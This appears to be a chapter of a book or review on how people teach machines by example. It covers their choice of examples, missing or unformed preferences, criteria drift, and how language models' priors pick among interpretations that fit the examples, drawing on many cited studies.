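Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied this harder case in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*. One hundred online workers used their phones to train a program to tell three similar household items apart, such as three jars of spice. They took 30 training photographs of each item, then 15 test photographs in all. Only one worker had extensive knowledge of machine learning, while 48 had a broad understanding and 51 had never heard of it or didn't know what it does. The researchers asked them to make the program recognize the items "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test.

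The researchers checked the photographs for four kinds of variation that human vision handles easily. The table shows how many people, out of 100, included each kind for at least one item in their first attempt.

| What varied | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the item in the picture | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Location or background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
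| None of these | 23 | 30 |

Only 11 people varied all four in training. People mostly thought to vary the item, such as its distance and which side faced the camera, and less often the room around it. Some avoided variation on purpose. Five of the 23 people who varied nothing said afterwards that consistency was important, and one described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same."

Uneven variation can also mislead a learning program. Forty-seven people varied something for only one or two of their three items. If someone photographs the cumin only on the stove and the other spices all over the kitchen, the stove becomes a reliable sign of cumin. A program that has learned to recognize the stove will pass every test of the cumin there. One participant suspected the background after a test, thinking the black stove behind the curry might look like the cumin's black cap.

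Mistaken ideas about the program also affected what people showed it. Of the 100 people, 98 included the logo or label in their training photographs, and some assumed the program would read the words. Four photographed the contents, such as loose cinnamon powder. A person would see that the powder and the jar belong together, but the program had only two very different pictures with the same name.

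After testing, participants trained the program again from scratch, with a larger bonus if it improved. Most kept the same approach. The only significant change in what they varied was that fewer people changed the background, possibly because they wanted their training photographs to look more like their test ones. The average F-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed items and false alarms, barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.749.

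The 22 participants who said they would change nothing had programs with an average F-score of 0.98 on their own test photographs, so they could see little reason to do anything differently. We don't know how well the programs would have worked elsewhere, because every participant used different items and Hong and colleagues had no common set of test photographs. The participants also had no use for the finished program, and someone who needed it might have taken more trouble.

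### Near misses

People are better at finding near misses when they can make up their own examples. Ouyang and Frank asked their 39 online workers to help a friend learn four text rules, explained in plain English: exactly five digits, three or more of the letter "a", ending in "s", and enclosed in square brackets. The workers invented between one and 13 strings for each rule. They often made a negative example by slightly editing a positive one, such as following 12345 with 1234. The researchers grouped strings that differed by only a couple of characters and found an average of 3.27 groups per set, compared with about five expected by chance. Of the 130 groups, 102 began with a positive example.

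Nobody had told these people about near misses or paid them extra for helpful examples. Some of their labels were wrong. For example, one person labelled 32140 as breaking the five-digit rule and later labelled 32146 as following it.

A negative example can also resemble a positive one without isolating a single requirement. To teach the bracket rule, one participant gave [dog], [cat] and [123] as positive examples and dog, cat and 123 as negative ones. These examples are correct, but each negative one drops both brackets, so they fit three rules: an opening bracket is enough, a closing bracket is enough, or the text needs both. Another participant included "ksuen]" and "[skfhme5" as negative examples, which rule out the first two.

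Cakmak and Thomaz used a stricter test than resemblance, counting a negative example as good only if it halved the number of remaining interpretations. Only about a third of the negatives in the HOUSE experiment did so. The rest were split almost equally between examples that gave Simon no new information and examples that changed too much at once. So some of the apparent difference between the two studies comes from how the researchers measured a near miss.

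The contrast with the graspable objects has more to do with what lies near the boundary. A participant who put an object near the middle of the ruler might well have been unsure how to label it, so it would have made a confusing first example. The string 1234 is also close to a zip code, but anyone who knows the five-digit rule can see that it breaks the rule. Strings are also easy to edit, whereas Khan's participants could only choose among the cards on the table. Participants who used the extreme strategy did eventually approach the boundary, so in both studies a clear case usually came before a difficult one.

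Ouyang and Frank's participants were also given the rule in words, as were the people who taught HOUSE, so they knew exactly which features mattered. The people training their phones could easily recognize their own cumin, but they had no list of the features that mattered. Many real users are closer to the phone users, because they turn to examples when they can't state the rule. Experiments with a stated rule therefore probably make people look better at choosing examples than they would be in ordinary use.

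Whether people give negative examples also depends on what they see the system do. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, the first three examples were all positive in 80% of tasks with the program designed for helpful examples. With the literal program, which guessed wrong more often, it was 48%, because people used negative examples to correct it. When a misgeneralization is hidden, people see no errors to correct, so they don't have this reason to give negative examples.

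### Examples written for a program

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's examples are good enough for software that writes programs from examples. Their 39 participants wrote up to ten examples for each of six rules about lists of numbers, such as "return the last element" and "say whether the list is in ascending order". Fourteen participants had no background in computer science, and the other 25 did but had no expertise in machine learning or this kind of software. Participants did not see what the software produced from their examples.

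The researchers gave each person's examples to five systems, one of them a language model, and recorded the accuracy of whichever did best. Random guessing would score 50%. For the 14 people without a computing background, average accuracy ranged from 85% on ascending order to 100% on counting the elements. None of the 14 conveyed ascending order perfectly. An expert who knew how the systems worked also wrote examples for each rule, and at least one system learned every rule perfectly from these.

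The participants did not give too few examples. To teach "return the largest element", they gave nearly seven on average, while the expert gave three. But they favored short lists and small numbers, which easily fit a simpler rule by coincidence:

| What the participant wanted | Examples the participant gave | What the software learned |
|---|---|---|
| The last element | Two lists, each with four elements | The fourth element |
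| Whether the list is in ascending order | Yes: 1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18; 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; and 0, 1. No: 3, 1, 12, 2, 7 | Whether the first element is less than 2 |
| Whether the list is in ascending order | Yes: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. No: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Whether the second element is at least as large as the first |

These are hidden misgeneralizations, and someone checking the learned rules with more lists of the same kind might well find nothing wrong.

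Randomly generated lists with correct answers sometimes taught the systems better than people's examples did. With only two examples, lists of up to 100 random numbers led to significantly higher accuracy than either group's own lists. With all ten, lists from participants with a computing background still led to lower accuracy than random lists of about the same length as people's, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The wider variety of numbers in the random lists probably helped. People tend to write 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 because it is easy to think of and clearly in order, but it also fits several other rules.

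The expert's advantage came partly from knowing the learner's prior. To teach "return the last element", the expert gave a single list of six numbers. This example also fits "return the sixth element", but the software chose the intended rule because it takes fewer steps to write in the software's language. Lists of four elements didn't work for other participants because "fourth" was simpler than "last". Someone who doesn't know how the software ranks rules cannot see why six elements work and four do not. A background in computing didn't supply this knowledge, and participants with and without one did not differ significantly on any of the six rules. When Hocquette and colleagues excluded examples that contained mistakes, participants with a computing background did worse on one rule, which removes a given number of elements from the start of a list.

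This study used a small language model from 2024. Today's much stronger models would probably infer "ascending order" from the lists in the table, because that rule is far more familiar than "the first element is less than 2". This would help people who want a familiar rule. But someone who wanted lists that begin with 0 or 1 could have given the same examples, and a model that favors familiar rules would then infer the wrong one.

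The choice of examples may matter less when the model also has a written definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of adding examples to a definition, and none did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. But automatic procedures chose the examples, so the result may not hold for examples that a user picks.

Even people who can see the software's response may fail to add an example that would clarify what they want. Lee (2017), in *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, gave online workers tasks that each came with an ambiguous example to build on. One example turned "1, −1" into "−1, 1", which could mean sorting the numbers or reversing them. A second example, such as "5, 2, 3" turned into "2, 3, 5", would have settled it. Of the 137 people who completed the tutorials, only 30 finished all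 five tasks. Most of those 30 had no programming knowledge or knew only basic concepts. Ambiguous examples were one of the more common mistakes in unsuccessful attempts, occurring 29 times. They were only part of the difficulty, because participants also had to divide some tasks into intermediate steps, and they left out a step 92 times.

### Instructions on how to choose

In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz tried to improve people's teaching. Twenty new participants taught HOUSE to a virtual version of Simon without any advice and then taught a second rule, ICE CREAM, which is a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Before the second rule, the researchers asked ten participants to use as few examples and questions as possible. They gave the other ten the efficient recipe of two positive examples followed by a near miss for each relevant property.

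| | HOUSE, physical robot, no advice | HOUSE, virtual robot, no advice | ICE CREAM, asked to be brief | ICE CREAM, given the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who left only one interpretation | 6 of 24 (25%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| People whose robot classified every object correctly | 14 of 24 (58%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Average number of interpretations left | 6.6 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |

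The values in the second row are higher than those in the first because Simon's majority vote can classify every object correctly even when some of the remaining interpretations are wrong. But ten of the 24 people who taught the physical robot stopped while it would still have misclassified something. Participants could ask Simon whether a particular object was a HOUSE, but when few interpretations remain, they differ on only a few of the 552 possible objects, and a person would have to build one of those to discover a mistake. Testing was quicker on the virtual robot, which may be why more people got a perfect result there.

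The recipe helped Simon learn faster. Over the first five examples, his F-score averaged 0.72, compared with 0.42 when participants in the same experiment had taught without advice. Seven of the ten people followed the instructions for positive examples, but only one taught the whole rule in the minimum of five examples. People again struggled with negative examples. They correctly changed one relevant property, but then changed it again instead of changing the next one. For instance, after seeing that a square on a yellow triangle is not an ice cream, Simon learns nothing from a triangle on a yellow triangle, because he has already learned that the top must be a circle. About half the negative examples in this group gave him no new information.

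Asking people to be brief did not noticeably improve the mix of good and bad examples they chose. They spent more time on each example, but the researchers think they stopped too early because they were trying to be efficient. Their examples left eight possible interpretations on average, compared with two for people given the recipe, but this difference was not statistically significant with only ten people in each group. Their situation is closer to everyday use, where people give a few examples to save effort and nobody hands them a recipe.

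## Which preferences do the examples leave out?

Another example narrows the version space only if two of the remaining interpretations disagree about it. Suppose they disagree on a fraction *p* of the cases from which a user draws examples. If the user draws *n* examples at random, the chance that both interpretations survive is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is zero, the chance stays at 1 however many examples the user gives. This happens easily, because the examples may all share a feature by accident, miss a rare case, or never bring two of the user's wishes into conflict. Examples also can't convey a preference the user hasn't formed yet, which is harder to fix because even the user doesn't know the answer.

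### A feature that never varied

Suppose the manager who wants expense claims of $250 or more flagged gives the software 30 labelled claims, all in dollars. The software could flag any claim whose number is at least 250, or any claim worth at least $250. Another 3,000 claims in dollars would also fit both rules. Then the Tokyo office submits a claim for 20,000 yen. The first rule would flag it, even though it is worth well under $250. One such claim among the examples would have prevented this, but the manager had no reason to think about currency.

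A feature can mislead even if it varies a little across the examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull horizontally unless another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, and in tests against white the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. The robot succeeded 44% of the time, which rose to 84% after the researchers traced the problem to the demonstrations and rebalanced the data. *CIVIL* (2025) argues more generally that when demonstrations contain misleading correlations, a robot's learned features will fail to explain the person's actions no matter how many demonstrations the person gives. Its remedy is a different kind of information, markers that the person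 puts in the scene to show the robot what matters.

The same gap can appear when people judge results. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both look right, but only the formulas will update when someone edits the sheet. A user who had seen only the pasted values might never have thought to ask for formulas.

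Their system writes checklists for grading spreadsheets by comparing several attempts at a task. Comparing attempts from three models led to revised checklists for 29 tasks. On 27 of those tasks, coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Revisions based on one model's attempt brought no such gain. The researchers tested the checklists on the same attempts they had used to revise them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how well it would work on new attempts. Some revised checklists also accepted a mistake that all three models had made, since comparing attempts can't reveal a mistake they share.

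### A case that never came up

Someone who orders groceries through a phone assistant always buys the same oat milk, and one week the shop has none. Their past orders don't show whether they would want another brand, cow's milk or nothing. If the milk runs out once in 400 orders, ten orders picked at random have a 97.5% chance of missing the event. A 95% chance of including it at least once would require about 1,200 orders. People who choose their own examples will probably miss such events even more often, because they start with clear cases.

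When a user's usual option is unavailable, the software has a signal that something is different. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone for a particular user, the assistants asked 2.3 times as many questions in this situation. They also got better at the decisions that they could make correctly only by asking. A rule learned from two-word names gives the software no such signal when it meets a three-word name, because the rule still produces an answer.

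### Two wishes that never conflicted

A consultant likes to keep their mornings free for writing and to see new clients within two days. They show a scheduling assistant ten meetings they were happy with, all of which took place in the afternoon and within two days. These examples fit both a consultant who would give up a morning for a client and one who never would, and a hundred more meetings like them would too. Even if the assistant assumes that the consultant gives each preference a numerical weight, any two positive weights fit. So if a new client can only meet at nine tomorrow morning, the examples don't determine whether the assistant should book the meeting.

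The assistant has to fall back on its prior, and a language model's prior is hard to determine. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' rankings of values in a general questionnaire with their rankings in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models gave relatively more weight to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. A model's answers about its general values are therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle the consultant's morning.

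A preference can also conflict with the situation. Someone who likes detailed answers may want a single sentence when a pan is on fire. *PairPref* (2026) tests assistants on pairs of situations with the same preference and the same request. The assistant should follow the preference in one situation but not in the other. A record of the user's ordinary requests would contain only situations where the assistant should follow the preference.

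An assistant can settle a conflict badly without anything looking wrong. On the *iPrefBench* tasks that conflicted with a user's past preferences, assistants got more of the user-dependent decisions wrong than they did on average, but the share of required actions they completed did not drop comparably. Across the whole test, the best assistant, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions and got 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right, but it succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks.

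### Preferences the user has not formed

In the cases so far, the user could have answered if asked, as the manager could about yen. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes someone buying hiking boots who doesn't know enough to answer. This person can state a size, a price and a color, but doesn't know that some boots run narrow, or that the depth of the lugs (the ridges on the sole) affects where it is safe to walk.

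Suppose this hiker specifies by example, picking out two pairs of boots they like, both with shallow lugs. The examples don't show whether the hiker wants shallow lugs or merely liked boots that happened to have them, and asking won't help, because the hiker has never thought about lug depth. Ten more pairs chosen for their looks would add ten more lug depths but no information about what the hiker needs.

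Saracay and colleagues' model of such users, CoPref, divides the features of a product into three types. The names come from information economics:

| Type of feature | What the user needs before forming a preference | Typical case | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Price | Ask, show options or explain |
| Experience | To see some options | Neckline | Show options |
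| Credence | To learn what the feature means | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

Let *F* be all the features that could matter and *Sₜ* the ones on which the user has a preference at turn *t* of the conversation. The user starts with a few search features. When the assistant brings up another feature in a way that suits its type, that feature joins the set:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ { f in F : the assistant's message addresses f in a way that suits its type }

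The user can answer questions only about features in *Sₜ*, and judges the final recommendations only by the features in *Sₜ* at the end. Earlier tests of such assistants mostly assumed that *Sₜ* equals *F* from the start, so the user could answer any question. An assistant can do well with such a user just by asking many questions.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Seven described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. Each person imagined buying a sweater and considered ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten without asking for help. Fourteen people asked for only one kind of help, and the other 11 asked for examples on some features and explanations on others.

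People who asked for examples then stated a preference in 85% of cases, and people who asked for an explanation did so in 75%. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and they didn't check whether it lasted or affected what anyone bought. Everyone who asked for help received it, so we don't know how many would have found an answer if the researchers had simply asked again. The study may also have missed some unformed preferences, because it counted "I don't care" as a settled preference, and people can easily say that about a feature they don't understand.

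People also differed in which features they needed help with. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone, so a designer can't decide in advance which features to ask about and which to explain.

### What happens when an assistant only asks

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly. A language model plays the shopper and can talk only about the features in *Sₜ*. The assistant can talk with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalog and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

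None of the five models tested succeeded with more than 56% of shoppers in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time on average when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but its success rate was 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. Part of such a drop comes from having to find out preferences at all. GPT-5.2's results show the separate effect of unformed preferences. It succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question, but only 27.7% of the time when some features required examples or explanations.

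In this test, unformed preferences give the assistant too little to search for and also keep the shopper from recognizing the right item. GPT-5.2 included the target among its recommendations for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it. The models asked many questions and showed many items, but none explained a technical feature without being asked. They also tended to describe items by the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

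The percentages depend heavily on the simulation. The researchers sorted each shopper's features into types by comparing the customer's past choices with the catalog, without asking anyone. This method makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book shoppers, so none of them can name a favorite author until the assistant explains something about authors. Many real readers could name one immediately. But the simulated shoppers are also easier than real people in one respect, because they never forget a preference or change their minds. All five models are also older than today's best. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that assistants ask questions when the user needs to be shown or told something than of how often this happens with real shoppers.

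Some evidence from real users suggests that showing options helps. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a writer who asks a language model for an essay with "a unique tone" but isn't sure which tone when asked. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the writer realizes they want something restrained but personally revealing. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer different options while a user's wishes are vague and to settle on one as they become clearer. In a study with 75 online workers, people who wrote with such a model were more satisfied and finished sooner than people who used the comparison models.

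### Criteria that change during judging

People can also revise a preference after they have started giving examples of it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues call this *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). Someone sorting pages into "about cats" and "not about cats" may be sure what counts until they reach a page about lions or a cat poster. Amershi reported in a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed about 37 labels each. For six of the nine, significantly more of the changes went in one direction, such as from yes to no, a pattern that careless slips alone would rarely produce.

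*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' criteria changed within a single session. Nine people who used language models in their work checked a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the software used these grades to choose automatic checks. Some participants thought of new criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

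The researchers named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. All nine participants could program, so a lack of technical skill doesn't explain the difficulty, and there is little reason to expect non-experts to avoid it.

Criteria drift is a problem for any system that keeps only the rules that fit every example. If someone rejects an output under a strict criterion and later accepts a similar one under a looser criterion, no simple rule may fit both grades. The system must then discard one of the grades or adopt a contorted rule, perhaps one that is strict about short tweets and lenient about long ones. People can also hide the change in their criteria. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

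Later studies found similar changes in other tasks. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for items such as job applications and student essays. The participants discovered their criteria gradually, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts made their criteria for a chatbot's answers more descriptive as they reviewed them. But when Chopra and colleagues gave eight experts in fields such as law and healthcare a system that derived criteria from the data, the experts quickly came to trust those criteria. They may have recognized what they wanted, or accepted a reasonable list because it was already there.

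People who look for difficult cases by themselves often find only one kind. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nine people with no professional experience of content moderation defined either "healthy food" or a type of misleading advertisement, so that software could find matching images. When they looked for borderline images on their own, they tried about seven searches each and often stuck to a single ambiguity. One person kept looking for healthy food served with fried food. Another said, "Sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." When the system chose the borderline images, people also considered food that was still being prepared and pictures in which food wasn't the main subject. The filters they made with the system improved more over a basic version than the filters they made alone, although with so few participants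 the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Is there a fixed target?

If people work out what they want as they go along, there may be no intended rule for the system to get wrong.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, and that asking about a preference helps shape it. There is good evidence for this. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing only the wording of the question moved people's stated preferences in the direction the researchers had chosen. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar older findings that people may choose A over B but rate B higher, and that they respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". If the answer depends on how someone asks, it seems arbitrary to call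 one version the real preference and the others errors.

But much of what people want is stable. Nobody who shortens a list of names wants "L. van" for Beethoven, however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements rest on real preferences, especially when one result is clearly better. They list signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and under different wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related views. Even when people can't state a preference in advance, their reactions may not be arbitrary. The writer who found one draft too emotional and the next too distant was apparently applying some standard to both. Kim and colleagues assume this in their simulated users, who can discover only preferences they already lean toward. They acknowledge that real users may have no initial leaning, which would give the assistant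 more influence over what they end up wanting. CoPref describes preferences as constructed but makes a similar assumption, because each shopper's target exists before the conversation begins.

Neither view fits every case, even for one person and one task. It makes more sense to treat the intended rule h\* as having an answer for some inputs but not others. If the user would give the same answer next week and under a different wording, a system that gives a different one has made a mistake. The system has instead made a choice for the user when the user's own answer would vary. That choice may still matter a great deal, and the user may want to know about it, but no number of earlier examples could have shown which choice was correct.

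This affects when researchers testing such systems should ask people for the right answers. In the study of personal comment filters, participants labelled their test comments before they built anything, whereas Wang, Stretcu and colleagues' participants labelled 200 test images after defining their concept. Early labels can penalize a system for following a considered change of mind, while late ones can reward it for having persuaded the user. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues had to give each participant a new concept for the second session, because participants had already made up their minds about the first one.

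## How do language models choose among the interpretations that fit?

When a user's examples fit several interpretations, a language model's prior determines which one it applies. Researchers can't read this prior the way they can read Flash Fill's ranking, so they give the model ambiguous examples and see which interpretation its answers match.

### Measuring a preference

Suppose someone gives a model eight reviews that praise films, labelled 1, and eight that complain about restaurants, labelled 0. The person might want to separate positive reviews from negative ones, or film reviews from restaurant reviews. A review that praises a restaurant shows which rule the model has adopted, because the model will label it 1 if it sorts by sentiment and 0 if it sorts by subject.

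Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, made this into a general test. For each pair of rules, h₁ and h₂, they chose 16 examples on which the two rules agreed. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed. If f(x) is the label the model gives to text x, its score for a rule *h* is

accuracy(h) = (number of test texts with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test texts)

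With only two labels, every answer agrees with exactly one of the rules, so the two scores add up to 100%. A score of 50% for each means that the model leans toward neither. (A model that ignored the texts and labelled everything 1 would also score 50%, because the researchers balanced the test set.)

### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues ran the test in January 2023 on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had trained one, davinci, only to continue text, and the other, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions as well.

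With reviews, both versions generally sorted by sentiment. When sentiment and another feature fitted the examples equally well, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 99.1% of the test reviews if the other feature was the final punctuation mark, 98.6% if it was the review's length, and 92.4% if it was the subject. Davinci chose sentiment over punctuation and length about as often, but split almost evenly between sentiment and subject. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that, with numbers, GPT-3 favored rules in which the output rises with the input, although examples could shift this preference.

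Two models can also draw different rules from the same examples. In another of Si's tasks, each text was a pair of passages. The label could show whether the first passage implied the second, or what kind of source the pair came from, such as government documents or fiction. Davinci followed the source on 88.5% of the test pairs and text-davinci-002 on only 34.1%. Someone who saved their 16 examples and later switched between these models would probably have got a different rule.

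Sometimes the model had no clear preference. In tests on online comments, text-davinci-002 followed toxicity 45.9% of the time when another feature, such as the comment's length, fitted the examples equally well. If a moderator's toxic examples all happened to be short, the model would mislabel about half of the comments for which toxicity and length point to different labels.

People also have priors, which may differ from a model's. In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models two labelled sentences that fitted two rules, then asked for the label of a third sentence on which the rules disagreed. People and models mostly scored around 50%, since the examples didn't show which rule applied. But when the right rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, such as "was not", people got every answer right and the models did not, possibly because negation stands out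 more to people. The 51 participants were spread over six rules, so only eight or nine people saw this one, and the result is suggestive at best. If it holds, someone could give two examples whose meaning seems obvious to them, and the model could still interpret them differently.

### How many examples it takes

Examples can overcome a prior if they separate the interpretations. Tamkin and colleagues tested how quickly this happens with AmbiBench, a set of six rules in three pairs:

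| One rule in the pair | The other rule |
|---|---|
| Is the subject a human or an animal? | Is the location indoors or outdoors? |
| Does the sentence mention a religious leader? | Is the pronoun "he" or "she"? |
| Does the sentence contain a proper noun? | Does it contain a negation? |

Each sentence has both features of a pair, such as the animal and the outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon". Without being told which feature matters, the participant labels a sentence X or Y, sees the right answer and goes on to the next, for 20 sentences in all.

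Both rules fit the first sentence, whatever its label. The computer sets the two features independently and at random, so each later sentence has a 50% chance of ruling out one of the rules. The chance that both still fit is about 6% after five sentences and less than 1% after eight. A learner that made full use of every answer would rarely need more than a handful of sentences to tell the rules apart.

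The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the 96 human participants, 16 for each rule. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the model superhuman, because the participants came from a single online pool and may have got tired or distracted. Every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner, which would make no mistakes once only one rule fit the examples. This shortfall shows that even the best model of the time did not use all the information in its examples.

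AmbiBench is also generous to the learner in two ways. Its random sentences soon separate the rules, which a user's own examples may never do, and all six rules use familiar categories. Si and colleagues tried to move text-davinci-002 from sentiment to less familiar rules, using four separate changes to the prompt:

- They replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule.
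- They used meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long", instead of 1 and 0.
- They added an instruction that stated the rule.
- They explained each label, for instance by writing after an example that the review ends with an exclamation mark and so the answer is 1.

The table shows how often the model then followed the intended rule on reviews where sentiment gave a different answer.

| Intended rule | No change | Deciding examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
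|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Short or long | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Contains a word in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Ends in an exclamation mark or a period | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | About 15% | 49.5% |

Any one of the changes was enough to make the model sort by subject. But when the intended rule was about capitals or punctuation, none of the changes made the model follow it even half the time. In the punctuation test, eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, and the model still sorted 98% of the reviews by sentiment. An ideal reasoner choosing between the two rules would have needed only one such example.

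Across all the tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the less standard rule on 30.5% of test texts before any change. Deciding examples raised this rate by 21.1 percentage points, slightly less than instructions (24.2) or meaningful labels (24.4) and much less than explanations (33.8). With davinci, deciding examples helped most, raising the rate by 18.6 points, while instructions lowered it by 2.4. So the best way to correct a wrong interpretation depended on the model, which most users would have no way of knowing.

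These percentages are for models that OpenAI replaced long ago. A current model would almost certainly follow an explicit instruction to look at the last punctuation mark, but someone who turned to examples because they couldn't put the rule into words couldn't write that instruction.

### Why more examples may not help

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyze the contest between examples and prior mathematically. They treat the model as approximately following Bayes' rule, under which the evidence for interpretation A over interpretation B adds up when we express it in logarithms:

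log odds of A over B = log prior odds + effect of the instruction + sum of the effects of the examples

An example that is equally likely under two interpretations doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the labels depend on sentiment rather than punctuation, and each example that fits only punctuation cuts those odds to a third. The odds don't fall to zero at once because the label might be a mistake. Four such examples leave sentiment slightly ahead, at 100 to 81, and a fifth puts punctuation ahead. Examples that fit both rules would leave the odds at 100 to 1, whether there were 16 of them or 1,600.

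For a task that the model met in training, under an instruction that training paired with it, Tong and colleagues prove that once there are enough examples,

|M − P| ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε

M is the probability the model gives to an answer, P is the probability it should give if it knew the intended task, and N is the number of examples. The prior affects only β, so its influence fades exponentially as N grows. How fast it fades depends on α, which reflects the competing task hardest to tell apart from the intended one. The last term, ε, is the error that arises because the model isn't a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Judging by the punctuation test, that error could be large in GPT-3.

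The proof assumes that the user's examples distinguish every pair of tasks, so it doesn't cover a user who never thinks to show a case where two rules disagree.

The user's wording can also pull the model toward the wrong task. Tong and colleagues describe a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". In the programming text that a model learns from, "revert" mostly means "undo". If the user says "revert" throughout, the word adds a fixed bias toward the wrong task, which enough good examples can outweigh. If each example carries a different unfamiliar label, the bias may grow along with the evidence. The theorem for unfamiliar wording depends on further assumptions about how the model extends what it learned to words that training never paired with the task, so it gives conditions under which examples can outweigh the bias but doesn't guarantee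 that they will.

A task entirely absent from training is even harder, because its prior probability is zero and no number of examples can raise it. Tong and colleagues suggest breaking such a task into familiar steps, but their analysis assumes the steps are given and doesn't explain how to find them.

### Choosing without telling the user

Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical task. An employee wants a model to write commands that create online storage folders for people. The employee gives two examples. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both place the folder in a data center region in Japan. Then the employee asks for a folder for Margaret Richards. The examples fit "always use the Japanese region" and "use a region that matches the person's name" equally well.

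Text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same national origin made it nearly perfect on other names of that origin, but the employee would first have had to suspect that names mattered. A wrong region is also easy to miss because it is a short code inside a command, and real commands can be much longer.

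Even examples unrelated to a question can change how a model reads it. The Russian company Yandex describes such a case in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its report on a new language model. During development, the researchers asked a version of the model a Russian question that literally means "How long do crows lay eggs for?" but was intended to ask about incubation. With no examples, the model replied that a crow lays 4–6 eggs. After one example, which gave the year of the poet Pushkin's birth, it replied with the breeding season. After two short question-and-answer examples, it gave the incubation period, 18–19 days.

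Yandex traces the problem to question-and-answer pairs that other models had written for the training data. One pair contained a similar question about crows, which could mean how many eggs, how long or when. The answer gave the number of eggs and the months without establishing which was meant. One model's unstated interpretation thus became part of another model's prior.

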